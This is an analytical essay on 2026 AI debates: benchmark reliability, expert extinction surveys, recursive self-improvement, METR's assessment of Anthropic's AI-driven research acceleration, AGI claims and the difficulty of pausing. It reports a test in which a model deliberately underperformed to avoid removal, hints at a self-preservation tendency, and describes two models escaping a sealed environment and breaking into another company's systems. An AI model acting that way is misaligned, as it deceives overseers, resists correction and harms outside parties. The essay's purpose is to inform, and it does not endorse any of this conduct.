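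It's hard to call this incremental, or to agree with Snoswell that the technology is "incompatible with reasoned thought". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick is to replace a geometric object with a related one from a different branch of mathematics. He wrote that the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeated a common saying that mathematicians only have a few tricks, which they use again and again. Mathematicians, then, also use known ideas in unexpected places, so even if that counts as pattern-matching, we can't infer much from the label about what AI can't do.

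Coghlan's version holds up better, because he said that LLMs lack a *reliable* capacity for understanding. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five could solve the problems at least some of the time, but not consistently.

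These scores don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong and a failure would look absurd. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Miscounting mugs in a picture is a real weakness, but it's poor evidence about logical or conceptual understanding.

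The two sets of results are consistent. Someone who wants a proof can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that a computer accepts, but most of life has no such checker. A plan with 100 steps, each 97% likely to succeed, would work only about one time in twenty if nobody caught the mistakes. Such compounding errors offer some protection against an AI with a long and complicated plan to defeat humanity. How much depends on whether the AI can notice its own mistakes and try again, and on how many tries it gets. They offer little protection against accidents or misuse, where one bad step may be enough and where, as Salmon argues, it doesn't matter whether AI is truly intelligent.

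### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Coghlan worried that speculative threats would draw attention away from biased automated decisions, job losses, copyright infringement and climate change, to which AI's heavy energy use may contribute. Eisikovits thought fears of a catastrophe obscured the subtler harms he described. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses an editorial in which the editors of *Nature* made a similar argument, telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

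Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

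Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One exception came in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably describe the evidence on immediate harms as mixed, and conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction.

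The experiments are good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make the public forget about bias and job losses. But participants saw only a handful of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every risk as very worrying, whereas parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complain of distraction from research and regulation as well as from discussion. Testing that complaint would require looking at what legislators and funders did.

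### Where the 5% figure comes from

Shafiabady's 5% is the median estimate AI researchers gave in surveys for the chance of "extinction-level outcomes in this century". She didn't name a survey, but the number and wording match Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

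Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three ways, giving each version to a different random group:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
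| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Shafiabady's "in this century" is closest to the last version of the question. The "5%" therefore includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and it comes from 655 answers. It also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers, and between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

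The answers aren't fully consistent, either. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the group that considered only loss of control gave the higher median. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI's abilities. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, and the same chance that they would do so in every *occupation* by 2116.

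AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends the figure in its *FAQ*. It points out that everyone who finished the survey answered two of four similar questions about extremely bad outcomes, and that the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This shows that small changes of wording don't change the figure much, though larger changes might matter more. Grace and colleagues themselves mention a related study in which college graduates gave estimates almost a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

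Low participation may be less of a problem than it looks, because the invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about AI risk, and checks found no large bias. A bigger concern is that experts in building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting. The respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. This error suggests that other abilities may also arrive early. It isn't evidence that the 5% estimate is too high or too low, because an AI can be very good at mathematics and still be safe.

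More recent numbers are hard to compare with these. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys of AI researchers, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. The audience at a Harvard event answered almost the same extinction question for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most, so this is better evidence about who attends such events than about the risk.

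*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a possible reason why experts disagree about "P(doom)", slang for the probability of catastrophe. Many of those surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In Grace and colleagues' survey, too, people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. They may have learned something the others hadn't, or they may have studied the subject because it already worried them.

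## The 2026 dispute over self-improving AI

In July 2026 The Conversation published two articles on whether AI has started to improve itself. Two computer scientists in Ireland wrote that it has, slowly, while two academics in Sydney wrote that today's AI can't make itself smarter. Both pairs have most of their facts right, and they disagree mainly because they mean different things by "self-improvement".

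### A slow loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. James McDermott and a colleague at the University of Galway trace the idea's history in an article that the South African site Stuff reprinted. They begin with Jack Good's intelligence explosion, set off by a machine that would be "the last invention man need ever make". In the 2000s the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", which would not be very powerful at first but could read and rewrite its own source code. Each version would write a better one, and Yudkowsky feared that the process could end in human extinction.

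Another reprint, News Arena's *Will recursive self-improvement spark AI superintelligence?* (2026), is presented as explaining why Anthropic's co-founder says this "is coming by 2028". Stuff's copy doesn't mention 2028. The co-founder, Jack Clark, actually saw a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

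The Galway authors explain that LLMs are good at programming because code is highly structured and easy to test, and there is plenty of it to learn from. Developers make LLMs with code, so an LLM can work on the software that will produce the next one. Their main evidence is that AI wrote 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production codebase in May 2026, up from under 5% in February 2025. The figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote. They also mention that the number of AI research papers has tripled in a decade, but this is weaker evidence because much of that growth probably came before LLMs could help write papers.

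They call the process slow because people still approve each step and training takes a long time, so a cycle lasts months or years. The process still worries them, partly because LLMs have deceived their human overseers. In a 2025 test, OpenAI told a model that if it scored over 50%, it would be considered too powerful and removed from the task. The model answered only four of the ten questions correctly, although it reliably did better outside the test.

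### Why Riemer and Peter think Altman is wrong

On 25 July, Sam Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into another company's systems. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney wrote a reply.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) judge Altman's claim by Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition of the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. They think today's AI neither surpasses human intelligence nor improves itself that fast.

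An LLM's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The models in the OpenAI incident therefore learned nothing from it. To get a smarter model, a company needs another training run, with new data that people have curated, tens of thousands of chips and an enormous amount of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models help by generating training data and writing code, but say that people start every round of training or engineering.

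They also say models have no goals of their own. An AI agent is an LLM running in a loop, and the software around it has to give it the goal again at every step.

Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass". They argue that human intelligence depends on having a living body with needs, and that people learn by acting in the world. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but does very badly at some things any child can do, so there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". People imagine one because LLMs talk like humans, an illusion that Riemer and Peter call "anthropomorphic seduction".

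They see the break-in as a gross failure of security governance. The models were trying to solve the test, and OpenAI's sealed environment had a hole in it. In their view, describing this as an AI "going rogue" blames the technology and excuses the company. This is close to Salmon's view that safety depends on the whole system. But a weaker model might never have found the hole, so OpenAI's security was inadequate partly because its models had become so capable.

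### A frozen model can help build the next one

Fixed weights don't prevent the process that the Galway authors describe. In a 1965 passage quoted by the blog Planned Obsolescence, Good wrote of a machine that could "design even better machines", which it could do without changing itself. If one version of Claude helps Anthropic build a better version, which then helps build a still better one, the process is recursive even though no version changes its own weights. Riemer and Peter ask whether a deployed model makes itself smarter, while the Galway authors ask whether AI development as a whole speeds itself up.

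The fact that people start every training run is more relevant, but starting a run takes very little time. The overall speed is limited more by how much of the work between one model and the next still needs people. Anthropic applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to this work. Suppose that work only people can do takes up a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes everything else eight times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 of the original time, so it goes about 3.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could go only five times faster. This limit disappears if AI takes over the last fifth as well, and progress then depends on things like the supply of computing power.

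The OpenAI test makes the claim about goals look too simple. OpenAI told the model what would happen if it scored well but, according to the Galway authors, nobody told it to avoid that outcome. Its training may have given it a tendency to keep itself in use. Whether or not we call that tendency a goal of its own, nobody had typed it into the prompt.

The missing ladder is a good objection to the claim that AI has surpassed human intelligence in general. It is a weaker objection to recursive self-improvement, which mainly requires AI to be good at AI research, and a model that sometimes miscounts coffee mugs could still be very good at that.

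### How much has AI sped up AI research?

AI's 80% share of the code doesn't measure its share of the research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, put the eightfold figure into several economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code was as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

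Anthropic's evidence on the rest of a researcher's job is mixed. Claude does best when someone else has set the target. In one regular test, it has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, though the exact multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

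Deciding what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what it would do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the researcher was making a mistake each time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

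Claude agents have also run a whole research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

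A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that none of this yet amounts to genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code AI should improve and have to check its work line by line. That checking may not stay in human hands. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to hand more of it to AI, and Claude already reads proposed changes to the company's code before anyone merges them.

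The best outside evidence came in November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of that increase.

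The doubling is far from certain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it does get free access to their models.

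Anyone who looked only at released models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that those models are consistent with progress jumping once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continuing at its old rate. Unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Measurement is becoming a problem for public models too, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

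METR's findings support the Galway article's main point, but suggest that "slow" may soon be the wrong word. They also support Riemer and Peter's objection to Altman. According to METR, AI still can't do major work on the core of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers see signs that it could soon. Doubling the speed at which a company improves its models is also still far short of Vinge's singularity.

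How much self-improvement accelerates AI development depends on whether research becomes harder as quickly as AI speeds it up. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The development times would be 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on. They never add up to more than 36 months, so in theory the company would develop infinitely many models in three years. In practice, a shortage of chips, electricity or data would intervene long before that. If each model instead makes research 1.5 times faster but the next improvement needs 1.5 times as much research, the company would release a model every 12 months indefinitely.

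METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of its most important findings, but also one of the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues, but concedes that this is a naive extrapolation.

### Has AGI arrived?

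In September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, so Nvidia had a stake in the claim. Huang had already announced AGI once that year, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a little more tentative: "For me personally, I do think we're there." If they are right, AGI came three years before the earliest date in Salmon's 2019 article.

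Neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI or named a test for it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, none of which is generally accepted.

The best evidence for Huang and Brockman's position is probably Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with no instructions. The player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

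Riemer and Peter are right that a model does nothing without the loop and software around it. But companies always supply both, so the abilities that matter for safety are those of the whole system. The gap between the two scores shows how much the software can matter, since changing it took the same model from a middling score to a nearly perfect one.

Astra's other results vary more. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The low scores are inconclusive without human scores for comparison. Some proposed tests are physical, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For older tests, such as Alan Turing's imitation game,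 the AGI Society has to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

The Navier–Stokes proof shouldn't be credited to Astra either. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated it, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. A company's systems can have an impressive range of abilities between them without any single system having them all.

Huang's declaration was premature by the usual definition of AGI. Astra is extremely good at mathematics and at unfamiliar puzzles, but nobody has tested it on enough other kinds of intellectual work.

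### Why slowing down is hard

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wrote that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". At the time, METR was working inside Anthropic to measure how much the company had sped up.

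The Galway authors had already argued that such calls tend to fail because of a coordination problem, since a pause works only if everyone joins it. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause large-scale development. Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook. Yudkowsky went further and said that people should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. No pause followed, and investment grew.

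Anthropic agrees and describes the difficulty in more detail. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that continued in secret could take the lead. If one company paused alone, a less cautious one might overtake it. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same. This promise requires nothing of Anthropic until they agree, and a company near the front might benefit from a freeze, but the coordination problem is still real.

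The Galway authors want governments to restrict some forms of AI research together, and to have the right to inspect AI companies. They complain that the EU's AI Act concerns only human misuse and doesn't mention recursive self-improvement. This is a little unfair, because the Act's introductory text does list models that train other models among the possible risks. Their point about unreleased models is stronger. The United States had begun to require authorisation before companies could release the most advanced models, but a company can use a model to speed up its own research without ever releasing it. (McDermott has an interest in another of their recommendations. He leads a new project on having AIs debate one another under human supervision, and the article ends by calling for urgent work of this kind.)

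METR's visit to Anthropic was a partial trial of inspection, and shows why a legal right to inspect might be needed. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which nobody outside the company could have established from released models. But METR was there by invitation, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the rest. Altman has said he also supports giving independent evaluators the same access as employees.

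Riemer and Peter call for guardrails, governance and education, and don't discuss a pause. But advocates of a pause can use their argument. If people still start every training run, they can also decide not to start the next one, and an inspector can ask who approved a run.

Any agreement would also need to define what triggers a pause. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the evidence that Anthropic had passed the point of "dramatic acceleration". Rival governments would need a much clearer threshold, since it is hard to tell whether even one cooperative company has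 crossed its own.
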